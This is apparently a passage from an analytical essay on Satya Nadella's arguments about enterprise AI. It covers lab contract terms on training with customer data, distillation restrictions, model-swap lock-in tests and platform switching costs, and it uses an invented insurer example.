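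PPC Land points out that the essay gives no estimate of how much value escapes this way. One insurer's 1,000 corrections would probably do little for a frontier model, but 1,000 from each of 100 insurers would give the lab 100,000 examples from the same industry. Each insurer could reasonably think its own corrections didn't matter, even though together they would teach the lab how their business works.

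### What the contracts promise

The largest labs' contracts with businesses already forbid much of what Nadella fears. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an article by Vagle and William Dinneen (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare, notes that every major AI provider has promised not to train on business customers' data. OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement. Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on customers' content.

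These promises don't fit well with Nadella's complaint that suppliers "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data". 林 reports that in the September interview on the All-In podcast, Nadella compared the situation to buying a database and then being told that the seller owns everything stored in it. The comparison exaggerates the labs' standard business terms.

But Vagle and Dinneen found gaps in the promises. The contracts protect inputs and outputs, but it's unclear whether those include patterns in how employees behave. For example, the contracts may not protect the fact that adjusters at this insurer keep overruling the agent on slow leaks, even though each correction they type is an input. A lab might also argue that it can use customers' content to write evals or improve routing, since neither is clearly training a model.

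Employees can also give up this protection by sending feedback. In its documentation for a connector to HubSpot, a customer database, Anthropic promises not to train on the data unless customers choose to provide feedback, according to PPC Land. An adjuster who reports a mistake through a feedback button may be giving the AI company the kind of correction that Nadella wants the insurer to keep.

A customer would struggle to discover a breach, because only the lab knows what it trained on. US trade secret law might help, but the customer would have to identify a specific secret among millions of words of prompts. Even if the customer won, removing the secret from a model's weights would be much harder than deleting it from a database.

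Labs can usually change their terms too. In August, Vagle and Dinneen wrote that Anthropic wasn't offering Fable 5, then its leading model, to organisations that didn't allow it to keep any of their data. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety work and didn't train on it. That may be a good reason, but customers who wanted the model still had to accept weaker terms than before.

Nadella proposes a "trust boundary" around a company's data, traces, evals, tuned weights and memory, which nothing can cross without the company's consent. Vagle and Dinneen suggest contract language that would come close to this. The contract would list the permitted uses of a customer's information and prohibit all others, instead of prohibiting only particular uses.

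Microsoft should have to meet the same standard. Copilot reads a company's email, files and chats, so Microsoft may be able to see more of the data a customer's work produces than a lab that only answers the customer's questions. In his July essay, Nadella predicted that customers would increasingly choose suppliers that prove they aren't using company knowledge to benefit themselves, but he named no Microsoft product or contract clause that would prevent Microsoft from doing so. Microsoft could provide some of that proof by letting outside auditors check what it uses to train its MAI models.

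### Training one model on another's answers

The labs also restrict what customers can learn from them. Anthropic gives customers its rights in a model's outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an archive of companies' terms. But another clause in the archive bars customers from using the service "to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval, so they may not be free to train such models even on outputs they own.

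OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar rule, and the company's *Business terms* describe two exceptions. Customers can use outputs to tune OpenAI's own models. They can also use outputs to build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that they don't distribute or sell those models.

Nadella finds it ironic that labs claim fair use when they train on public data and then restrict distillation of their own models. He has a point about fairness. But when he warns about learning that "flows in only one direction", he leaves out that the labs' promises restrict them too, so on paper neither side can freely train on what it gets from the other. The labs still have an advantage because they can see how customers use their models, while their own training is hidden from customers.

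These restrictions affect the third step of Nadella's method, in which a company uses a frontier model's traces to choose or tune a cheaper one. It isn't clear whether an insurer's private claims model "competes" with OpenAI, because the insurer doesn't sell the model but does use it instead of calling OpenAI's. The exception for private classifiers suggests that OpenAI thinks the rule could cover some models that customers never sell, since otherwise it would hardly need the exception.

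A trace contains material from several sources, so the insurer needs to separate them:

| Part of the trace | Who produced it | Can the insurer tune an open-weight model on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim documents and policy rules | Customers and the insurer | Yes, subject to privacy law |
| "Pay", "reject" or "refer" | Frontier model | OpenAI's exception allows it for a private classifier |
| Written reasoning and draft letters | Frontier model | Doubtful without the lab's permission |
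| The adjuster's decision and reasons | The insurer | Yes |

A decision engine fits OpenAI's exception well because it only chooses from a list. An agent that investigates a claim and writes to the customer is a riskier case.

Staying within the terms may not cost much for simple tasks. Suppose the insurer has 5,000 traces and adjusters have already checked 1,000 of them. Paying people $2 each to decide the other 4,000 claims would cost $8,000, and the insurer could then train on their decisions instead of the model's. But if each trace records an agent working through dozens of steps, and paying a person to produce an equivalent would cost $200, the total would be $800,000. The restrictions will therefore matter much more as companies move from classifying claims to automating whole jobs.

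The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation* reports that the bans mainly target Chinese AI companies. A lab is unlikely to sue an insurer, but the insurer shouldn't base an important system on the lab choosing not to enforce its contract. It could ask for written permission, or collect its traces from an open-weight model whose licence allows this use. The open-weight model would be less capable than the one Nadella recommends starting with.

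Nadella wrote in July that companies "will demand the rights" to tune their own models on outputs. But in his account of Unilever's claims system, he doesn't name the frontier model that supplied the traces or explain what its terms allowed. Other companies would need to know both before copying the method.

Demand for models that companies can run and tune themselves seems to be growing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through an AI gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. Open-weight models also make the trust boundary easier to enforce, because a company can run them without sending anything to the developer.

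### Replacing the model

Suppose the insurer runs Nadella's lock-in test, swapping the model and repeating its evals, on 500 past claims:

| System | Claims settled correctly |
|---|---|
| Model A, with instructions written for it | 94% |
| Model B, with the same instructions | 76% |
| Model B, after two weeks of work on the instructions | 92% |

The insurer can leave model A with two weeks of engineers' time and a small loss of accuracy, though from the second row alone it would conclude that it was tied to that model. Two weeks is fast enough to respond to a price rise but too slow if model A disappears overnight, so the insurer should keep model B's instructions up to date as well. Running 500 claims through a model at $0.60 each costs $300, which is little to pay for that protection.

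If model B had stayed at 76%, it might have been a worse model. The insurer could check by giving both models the documents for each claim without the agent's accumulated memory or tools. If B did as well as A on that test, the problem would lie in something built around A. If B did worse, the insurer would depend on A until someone released another model that could do the job, even with better software.

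The evals also have to be independent of model A. Suppose both models are right 94% of the time but make their mistakes on different claims, and the insurer uses A's answers as the answer key. Model A scores 100%. Model B loses marks both for its own mistakes and for correctly disagreeing with A's, so it scores 88%, and the company would see a 12-point drop even though the two models are equally accurate.

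### Replacing everything else

Microsoft supplies much of what stays in place when a customer changes models. The customer can run its agents in Foundry, store its data in Fabric and give the agents context through Work IQ. CRN reported that more than 17,000 customers were using Foundry and Fabric together in July, up 60% in a year.

Here are some invented costs for replacing each part of the insurer's system:

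| Part | Work required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewrite and test the instructions | $8,000 |
| Harness | Rebuild connections to tools and approval steps | $60,000 |
| Memory | Convert and check two years of notes | $30,000 |
| Data platform | Move records, recreate permissions and retrain staff | $250,000 |

The model accounts for about 2% of the $348,000 total. Real proportions will vary a lot, but a company that tests only the model could miss nearly all the cost of leaving.

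Javaid Sofi also wants companies to test whether they can move the whole system. Writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he compares interchangeable models to the factories that assemble iPhones. One study found that Chinese labour captured about 1% of the price of an iPhone 7 and Apple 42%. Sofi thinks all AI work could come to depend on the cloud, while the models themselves would be replaceable.

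So the insurer depends less on any one lab, but much of that dependence has moved to Microsoft. Each improvement the insurer makes with Microsoft's tools may make Microsoft harder to leave. It can limit this by keeping its traces, corrections and evals in ordinary files outside the platform, which costs little and lets it test a replacement.

From January 2027, Sofi writes, the EU's Data Act will remove one of the barriers by stopping cloud providers from charging customers to take their data out. In the example, that would help with part of the $250,000, but the insurer would still have to rebuild its permissions and retrain its staff.

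Nadella has called for common standards too. In the All-In interview, he asked why different families of models couldn't share KV caches, and said that a user's memory shouldn't be locked to a single model. Sharing caches would be difficult because each one holds numbers calculated with a particular model's weights. It also matters less for independence, since a new model can process the original text again. Portable memory would be more useful to the insurer, particularly if it could move between clouds as well as models.

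Nadella also recalled that Microsoft once worried people would use Windows less if it worked with Unix, a rival operating system. Instead, use went up, and the company won more business customers. If he expects openness to help the labs in the same way, he could let Microsoft's customers export an agent's memory, traces and permissions in a form that Amazon's or Google's cloud can use.
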